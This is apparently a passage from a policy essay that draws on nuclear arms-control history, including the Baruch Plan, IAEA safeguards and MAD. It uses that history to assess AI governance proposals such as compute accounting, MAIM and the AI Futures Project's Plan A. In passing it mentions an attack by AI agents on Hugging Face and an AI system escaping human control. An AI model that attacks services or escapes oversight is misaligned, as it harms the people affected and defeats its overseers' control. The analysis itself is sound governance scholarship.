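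Two of the plan's technical assumptions were wrong. Nobody can denature nuclear fuel the way the report described. Uranium ore also turned out to be much more common than people thought in 1946. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history published by Los Alamos, that this had made control of the mines unworkable by the 1950s. An international authority set up in 1946 would have had to redesign itself within ten years. An AI treaty that depends on one bottleneck could face the same problem.

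### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and rewrote parts of it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the versions, along with the Soviet alternative that Andrei Gromyko proposed five days after Baruch's speech.

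| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of dangerous plants | International authority | International authority | National governments |
| Owner of mines | International authority | Mostly private firms, under inspection or licence | National governments |
| First step | Exchange of information, in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
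| American bombs | Given up late, on no fixed date | Given up once controls and penalties were working | Destroyed within three months |
| Penalties | None stated | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Set by each country's own laws |

Acheson's committee had left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch wanted penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Several critics, including Acheson, thought the veto hardly mattered, because the real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had emphasized the issue so much in public that he could not easily drop it.

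The order of the steps mattered more. The American offer, as Evatt relayed it to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, required a working system of control and punishment before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Gromyko's proposal had the opposite fault, because it would have disarmed the only nuclear power before anybody could check that others were not building bombs.

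Neither side changed its position in the following six months. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that when Gromyko asked for time to consider the final text, Baruch gave him three days. On 31 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote achieved nothing. The commission stopped meeting in 1949, a few weeks before the first Soviet test.

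### Two explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. Any plan in stages gives someone an advantage at each stage, and the two sides disagreed about how large the advantages were. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb. Many American officials were half-hearted about the plan, since they wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for years. Stalin had committed himself in August 1945 to building a bomb. Better drafting would probably have made little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something as drastic as Stalin's early death, or two superpowers with equal forces.

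The RAND study *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (Boudreaux and others, 2025) puts more weight on the Baruch Plan's terms. Hatz reports its argument that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

Both RAND's account and Zaidi and Dafoe's support writing a treaty whose early steps burden both sides about equally, but Zaidi and Dafoe's account suggests that such a treaty would probably not be enough while the rivalry stayed as it was.

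The Soviet evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files that show him approving a public call for permanent international inspection that November. His foreign minister had proposed it because the Americans were gaining an advantage by saying that the Soviet position lacked any control. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. However, Summerscales reports that the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, which suggests that Baruch's terms did some harm and may have made an unlikely agreement impossible.

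In the IAEA Bulletin (1986), a scientific adviser from that period points out that a Soviet proposal of 1947 closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He thinks that adopting something similar in 1948 might have slowed the arms race considerably or even prevented it. That is hard to believe unless the inspectors had been very good, because the Soviet government was already two years into a secret crash programme to build a bomb.

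When the talks failed, American generals, newspaper columnists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Truman did not take the advice, partly because the public was tired of war.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty of 1968

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain, called Atoms for Peace. The United States would share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. His proposal led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has two jobs that are in tension. It must spread the benefits of nuclear energy and ensure that its help serves no military purpose. The Agency inspects nuclear plants that others own, whereas the Atomic Development Authority would have owned the plants itself.

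Sharing nuclear technology helped some countries develop the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. Summerscales also names France and Pakistan as countries that received civilian help and later built weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. It recognised as nuclear powers the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other member promised never to acquire one and to let the IAEA check. In return, they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty looked feeble at first, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares its early years to a white picket fence. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil and South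 Africa, whose nuclear programmes worried their neighbours, also stayed out for many years. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, begin with a declaration. A country that joins the treaty lists all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it, and gives the Agency the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to confirm that each plant matches its design.

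Then comes accounting. Operators divide each plant into zones, record everything that enters or leaves, and periodically stop to measure what is there. The Agency calculates the "material unaccounted for" as

(opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 2,000 and ships 1,900. It should have 600 kilograms left. If its operators measure only 597, then 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. That is less than the 8 kilograms the Agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it may be a measurement error. But errors grow with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to within one percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for roughly ten bombs.

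Accounting alone therefore cannot protect a large plant, so the Agency adds seals and cameras. After measuring a container, an inspector closes it with a seal that shows tampering, and does not have to measure it again while the seal is intact. Cameras cover the places that anyone moving material would have to pass through. Inspectors return to count items, check seals, take samples and measure radiation with instruments, many of which Los Alamos developed. How often they return depends on how fast a government could turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, the Agency aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

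These inspections check what a country has declared. Iraq joined the treaty and passed its inspections through the 1980s while secretly trying to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, including with magnets like those the Manhattan Project had used. Inspectors learned how far it had got only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let them into any site they named.

In 1997 the Agency's members agreed on a model Additional Protocol to deal with hidden programmes. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and factories that make parts such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces for stray particles, which can reveal enrichment that happened years earlier. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but doing so is voluntary, and some of the countries that most worry the Agency have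 not.

### What the inspections achieved

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the IAEA then checked its records. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. About 190 states belong to the treaty.

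The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only one reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Bombs are expensive, and many countries that could have built them, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection instead. The treaty's inspections let a country that did not want the bomb prove it to neighbours who might otherwise have started their own programmes.

Inspectors have mostly been better at detecting violations than governments have been at stopping them. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz became public in 2002. After more than twenty years of inspections, sanctions and one agreement that the United States abandoned, the IAEA's board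 found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day.

The treaty also did not restrain the countries it allowed to keep nuclear weapons. The superpowers went on to build well over 50,000 warheads between them. They cut their arsenals steeply from the late 1980s, but the Quincy Institute argues that nuclear cooperation among the great powers has since broken down, with China now a third competitor.

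### AI proposals built on these precedents

In a modern version of the Acheson-Lilienthal idea, an international body would have a monopoly on the most dangerous AI work. Hatz cites Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who revive international control while accepting that it would require states to give up a good deal of sovereignty. They also outline a looser "NPT+", in which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI but would have to follow rules for its use and share its benefits. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible for superintelligence than one powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports that conclusion for a rivalry like that of 1946, but it doesn't show that partial enforcement would be enough. Nuclear deterrence gave countries some protection from the bombs that the NPT failed to prevent,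 but an AI system that had escaped human control might not respond to threats.

An "IAEA for AI" is the more popular idea. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested that any project above a certain level of capability or compute should answer to an international authority that could inspect, audit and restrict it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he feared ending up like Oppenheimer, he named the IAEA as a guide (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*).

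A treaty sets a clear limit for IAEA inspectors to check, that no nuclear material is diverted to weapons. An AI agency would need a comparable limit before its inspectors had anything to check, a point that comparisons with the IAEA often omit. Several of the studies that Hatz reviewed recommend borrowing from more than one institution rather than from the IAEA alone.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name and its bargain from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The countries that lead in AI would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of AI widely, and keeping advanced chips from countries that refuse to join. The chip restriction would give outsiders a reason to accept the other two commitments. But India complained that the 1968 treaty divided the world permanently into haves and have-nots, and a club of rich states that decides who may have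 chips invites the same complaint. The history of Atoms for Peace also suggests that the club should be careful about what it shares. It could withdraw access to a model that it ran in its own data centres, but once it had exported chips, the buyer could use them for anything.

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and monitor runs above 10²². Owners of more than 16 H100s, the standard AI chip of 2023, or the equivalent would have to keep them in registered sites open to inspection. Sixteen of those chips, working at 40 percent of capacity, would need about five years to reach the limit:

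10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Its drafters believed the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it straight away, but they acknowledged the political will did not exist.

### Are chips like uranium?

All these plans need something inspectors can count. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that nuclear-style control may suit AI if the technology poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. AI chips are the best candidate for such an asset.

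Sastry and others make the standard case for controlling compute in their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They stress that chips are tangible and that very few companies can make the best ones. In that respect chips may be easier to control than uranium, which many countries can mine. But as Hatz notes, Sastry and others also concede that releasing a trained model has no nuclear parallel.

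| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips and models |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Ore in many countries, enrichment in few | Advanced chips from very few factories |
| Detection | Radiation and stray particles | Power use, heat and purchase records |
| Accounting | Material cannot be copied | Chips cannot be copied, but models can |
| Amount needed | Changes little for a given bomb design | Falls as training methods improve |
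| Civilian use | Mainly power stations | Most of the economy |

Accounting for materials is the most useful part of the nuclear comparison, but it works for chips and not for models. Nuclear safeguards work because plutonium that leaves one place must turn up in another. The same is true of chips, so an agency could keep a register of them, seal racks that were out of use and investigate any chips that went missing. But a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original where it was, so an inventory would not show a loss. Chip accounting could therefore limit who trains or runs a large model, but inspectors could not use it to find out who has one.

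Mauricio Baker's study of nuclear arms control verification (2023) is more optimistic than most. Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could be about as hard as problems that nuclear inspectors have managed before, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Sampling is one reason to think so. If a secret training run uses a fraction *f* of a country's registered chips, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one that is involved is

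1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a prohibited training run uses one percent of a million chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of detecting it. This assumes inspectors can tell what a chip has been used for. Engineers would have to design chips or attached devices that keep a trustworthy record without revealing a company's trade secrets or an army's plans. The conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the Baruch Plan would return on a smaller scale, though a device that reported only whether a limit had been broken would reduce it.

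Sampling also does nothing about chips that are missing from the register, which was the problem in Iraq. A site with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation draws about 140 megawatts and is hard to hide. One with 10,000 draws about 14 megawatts and would look like many other data centres or factories. In 100 days it could perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64×10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than was used to train GPT-4 and 35 times the limit in the draft agreement. Inspectors would need sales records, intelligence and informants to find such a site. A register started now would also begin with millions of chips that nobody had tracked since they left the factory.

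More efficient training makes hidden sites more dangerous every year. If a limit is *L*, a dangerous model takes *C* operations today, and researchers cut the compute it needs by a factor of *g* each year, the limit stops protecting anyone after

log(*C*/*L*) ÷ log(*g*) years

A model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, and after about 2.6 years if they became six times as efficient. A treaty can lower its limit as methods improve, but the limit would eventually cover computers that ordinary people own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty therefore also bans some research. The research ban is the hardest part to verify, since a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a small machine.

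Uranium enrichment also became more efficient, which made it harder to control. The porous-barrier plants of the 1940s were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work with only a few percent of the power and fit into an ordinary-looking hall. A Pakistani network copied a European design and sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The inspection system was weakened but survived, because a bomb still needed about as much enriched uranium as before. No one knows of a similar minimum requirement for AI.

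Horowitz and Kahn object that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI brings advantages by degrees, so any line a treaty draws will look arbitrary to someone just below it. They also doubt that high-end chips will remain the main constraint. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but they see no similar point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. So although parity was enough for the superpowers to agree on limits, two AI powers at parity might each still gain a lot by pulling ahead.

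A treaty on chips is still possible. The evidence suggests that hardware controls can gain some years, and more if they start before training methods improve much further, but that a treaty meant to last would need something else to replace them.

### Agreement after the shock

Every agreement to limit nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima. Niels Bohr asked for talks before anyone had used the bomb, but he failed to bring them about. Most later improvements in nuclear control followed another alarming event. The hotline between Moscow and Washington and the first test-ban treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. India's test in 1974 led supplier countries to coordinate their export rules. The Additional Protocol followed the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

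The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other, and Boudreaux and others doubt that the major powers will agree on AI before they share an idea of what stability would mean.

For AI, a shock on the scale of Hiroshima might come too late to help. Governments have occasionally acted without waiting for an accident, as when they banned military bases from Antarctica in 1959 and nuclear weapons from orbit in 1967. Those treaties were easy because nobody had to give up much that they wanted, whereas limits on advanced AI would require giving up far more.

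Rivals can also share a vulnerability without being able to destroy each other. American and Chinese leaders who both feared losing control of a superintelligence would each have a reason to hold back if the other did, as in the high-danger version of the race game. But leaders would need evidence of the danger that they found convincing. In 1946, Stalin still did not much fear the bomb, even though he had seen photographs of Hiroshima.

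### Talks on AI in 2026

American and Chinese officials first met formally to discuss AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, takes this agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. The agreement does not provide for inspections. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* objects that governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to enforce the principle, and that the nuclear powers have held no sustained talks about putting it into practice.

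Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit on AI training, despite Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026 and American steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. Sharing safety techniques may be easier than agreeing on limits, but it still requires trust. Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarises, found that the more complex the technology, the more each side had to reveal to help the other.

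The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can inspect anything. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

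The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of experts that February, finds no international mechanisms for governing AI. That is slightly too strong, since a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in 2024, but the convention exempts national security and doesn't limit how capable a system may be. A hotline is the most concrete measure the two leading AI powers have discussed. Moscow and Washington agreed to set up theirs in 1963, less than two months before the first test-ban treaty and soon after they had come close to nuclear war.

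## Nuclear deterrence and the threat to disable a rival's AI project

The United States and the Soviet Union had no treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals until 1972, yet neither attacked the other. The usual explanation is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by attacking. Two recent proposals for AI take their names from it. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China would agree to give each other the means to destroy their newest data centres. Most of the objections arise because a state relying on either proposal would have to strike first, whereas a nuclear power threatens to strike back after an attack.

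### How mutual assured destruction works

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued in the 1950s that America's vulnerable bomber bases could tempt an enemy to attack. The United States then put missiles in underground silos and on submarines, where enough would survive an attack to strike back. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union could also strike back after being attacked.

Besides weapons that can survive an attack, deterrence requires each side to know roughly what the other has, and from the early 1960s satellites provided much of that knowledge. Both sides must also recognise the act that will bring retaliation, and a large nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Finally, the threat must be believable. Ferguson credits Henry Kissinger with seeing in 1957 that threats to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because the risk of Armageddon was so high. A threat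 to retaliate is easier to believe, since a country that has suffered a nuclear attack has less left to lose.

The United States and the Soviet Union became vulnerable to each other because each built weapons the other could not stop. Neither government chose this arrangement, and American planners kept looking for ways to destroy Soviet missiles before launch. MAD became a policy only when officials decided to preserve the vulnerability, which is why Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, opposed large missile defences.

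Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its rival can intercept 100. If the country attacks first, 900 get through, so the defence is nearly useless. But if the rival attacks first and destroys 900, it can intercept the remaining 100. A weak defence therefore helps the side that attacks first. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this reasoning when McNamara put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

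People still disagree about whether mutual assured destruction prevented nuclear war or the world was lucky. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1949 to 2026 would have been about 46 percent, compared with 93 percent if the annual chance had been 0.1 percent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war are therefore weak evidence about which annual figure is closer to the truth, though the higher one would make a war very likely within a few centuries.

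### The MAIM proposal

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state that built superintelligence would threaten every rival's survival if it kept control of it, and endanger everyone if it lost control. Either way, rivals would have reason to disable the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. They claimed that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, much as mutual assured destruction (MAD) existed before it became a policy.

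Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, whom states cannot reliably deter. The third, competitiveness, means staying strong, for example by making advanced chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan and by adopting AI in the armed forces. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because rivals could easily find its data centres and would sabotage them.

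The claim that MAIM already exists is hard to test. American export controls slow Chinese AI, and the two countries presumably spy on each other's laboratories. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why nobody has seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. The question still stood in late 2026, when, by Amodei's account, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors for months. Governments may be hiding what they do, or may not yet believe that superintelligence is near. Without more evidence, MAIM looks more like a prediction of how governments will behave than a description of how they behave now.

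### Seeing the danger and drawing a line

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) soon replied in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that they doubted MAIM would be stable. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that governments would rarely know enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war over it. American intelligence took about four years to correct its estimates of Soviet missiles, which are much easier to count than advances in software.

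Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real violations were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of crossing the danger line in any year. Spies detect nine crossings in ten, but they also raise a false alarm in one out of every ten years without a crossing. The chance that an alarm is real is then

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

A state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

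Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think security at most laboratories is lax enough for a capable state to learn a good deal about their work, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds the inspection argument circular, because a state has to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one. Spying could solve that problem only while laboratories stay easy to penetrate. A company that keeps spies out to protect its models also denies rivals the information that would reassure them under MAIM.

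Hendrycks and Khoja suggest a red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out entirely on their own. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are for months to years.

MIRI doubts that anyone could tell when recursion had begun. Companies automate their research a little at a time, so a state could keep taking small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to act. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model can do, and they can improve it considerably after training. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* puts a clear red line first among the things that make MAD work.

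Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work even if the threshold for retaliation is somewhat vague. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company that automates another tenth of its research may not think it has crossed any line, whereas a state that shuts down another country's power grid knows it has done something hostile. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could detect violations of that rule more easily, but the rule would delay some of the benefits of AI.

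### Stopping a project without starting a war

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier AI is exposed, because its data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and the best chips come from fragile supply chains. Both points may be correct, because a state might be able to cripple one project but not stop a whole industry.

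MIRI expects sabotage mainly to cause delay, since developers can return to an earlier version of a model and carry on. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, and both kept advancing more slowly. Suppose each attack costs a project two months and attacks come every six months. A project that needs a year of uninterrupted work would then take

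12 ÷ (1 − 2/6) = 18 months

Sabotage stops the project only if each attack sets it back by at least the time that passes before the next one. Delay could still be valuable if governments used it to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

A threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. Suppose that giving up is worth 0, winning is worth 10 and suffering sabotage costs 1 in wasted investment. If *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, racing pays whenever

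10 × (1 − *s*) > *s*

which is true for any *s* below about 91 percent. A rival could make racing less attractive by threatening other things the state values, but MIRI warns that such threats carry a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Rivals would begin with minor sabotage and make clear what would follow. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and if it refused every offer to talk, others would know what it intended. They add that sabotage can deter even when nobody knows who did it. That is true of sabotage meant only to make a project fail, but a warning must be recognized as sabotage, because a state that mistakes the damage for an accident will not learn that it has crossed a line.

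In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than to retaliation under MAD. This analogy is better, but the precedents are discouraging. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq went on to enrich uranium in secret. Neither Iraq nor Iran could reply with nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. China now has hundreds of warheads, so an attack on its data centres would be far riskier than any of these precedents.

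### Whether to protect data centres

MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect them in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller, whose Rideout strategy relies on resilience, recommend nearly the opposite. So does Mazarr, who would disperse, conceal and defend AI infrastructure.

Both camps can cite the Cold War. Strategists then thought it stabilising to protect the weapons a country would use to retaliate, and destabilising to protect its cities. Protecting a data centre could have either effect. If the data centre mainly keeps the economy and the country's defences running, protecting it is like putting missiles on submarines, because its owner has less reason to panic in a crisis. If it is about to produce a decisive weapon, protecting it is like building a missile shield, because its owner can seek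 dominance without fear. The same data centre could serve both purposes, and a rival might not be able to tell which one it was serving.

Mazarr argues that MAIM turns the logic of MAD upside down. Peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance:** the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against shared dangers such as AI-designed pathogens.
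- **Intelligence:** the United States would watch foreign AI closely and look for early signs of misuse or loss of control.
- **Investment:** it would keep up with other countries, so that it never had to fear falling decisively behind.
- **Resilience:** it would strengthen infrastructure, cyber defence and disaster recovery. Mazarr considers this the most important element.

Mazarr's strategy rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one side a decisive advantage. He expected a series of smaller alarms, possibly within months, and the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face fits that forecast. But his strategy would be at risk if AI research suddenly accelerated, because governments would be most tempted to break their promises when they had little time left to become resilient.

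In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House published a collection of essays by Kreps and colleagues on whether an AI lead would be as decisive as MAIM assumes. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. No state could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the target could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep them off computer networks. So even a state far ahead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

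Hendrycks and Khoja think the greater danger is that the leader in AI would keep inventing new weapons faster than others could respond. Fearon's argument is weaker for weapons nobody has imagined, though a state would also struggle to test those under realistic conditions of nuclear war. Karl Mueller, who worked on the first RAND reply, adds in his own essay that beliefs could matter more than capabilities, because a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack.

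The essays also differ on speed. Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer, because it would shorten the ambiguous period before AGI. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes companies and governments cut corners.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes openness but slower AI development. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new one recommends a course, called Plan A, rather than forecasting what governments will do. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2040*, explained the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, also in July 2026.

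The first of the plan's four principles is to buy time. Governments would ban the rapid gains that could come from fully automated AI research but allow steadier progress. By the mid-2030s AI would outperform top human experts, and development would pause at that level. Researchers would use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment, and the pause could continue indefinitely if they failed.

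The second principle is open research. Companies would publish what happens in their research data centres in near real time, including how they design and train their models, but would keep customers' conversations private. Scientists, rival companies and foreign governments could then look for dangerous work or hidden biases. Each country would still regulate its own companies, with no world regulator.

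The third is to spread AI widely. With the main methods public, dozens of companies around the world could catch up, and no company or government would have an overwhelming lead. Life would still change quickly. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, so governments pay citizens a dividend.

The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with hardware overhang. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a final race that might once have taken a year could take a month. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres. New American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres abroad, where its rival could reach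 them without attacking the owner's homeland. The scenario puts the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada.

Kokotajlo wants this destruction to be too costly to use in a trade dispute, but bloodless enough to avoid a world war. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls Plan A a version of MAIM. Both plans involve attacking data centres to prevent something worse, but under MAIM each state sets and enforces its own limits, while Plan A depends on a negotiated deal. That deal would rely mainly on openness from day to day, with destruction as a last resort.

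| | MAD | MAIM | Plan A | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance | A serious breach or collapse of the deal | An attack or AI disaster |
| Main response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of the AI project | Destruction of both sides' new data centres | Recovery, and retaliation if attacked |
| How it begins | Neither side can escape it | Each state makes its own threats | The United States and China agree to it | American policy and mutual promises |
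| What stays vulnerable | Cities | AI projects | New data centres | As little as possible |

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of governments adopting something like Plan A at 5 to 20 percent. Even if they did, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. He defends the plan as less bad than the alternatives he knows of.

### What could break Plan A

Kokotajlo worries most that regulators would approve something dangerous. He imagines that a new American president favours AI and researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies announce that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts but are unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger that will probably not materialise, and the United States goes ahead.

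A secret project is another threat to a deal. Kokotajlo thinks that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress sits in large data centres that governments could declare, which would leave little for a hidden project. He also argues that if a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's much larger open ones could do it in months, so the world without a deal would be even more dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for a deal, but it does not show that the deal would hold. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions, Larsen (2026) says the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain about them.

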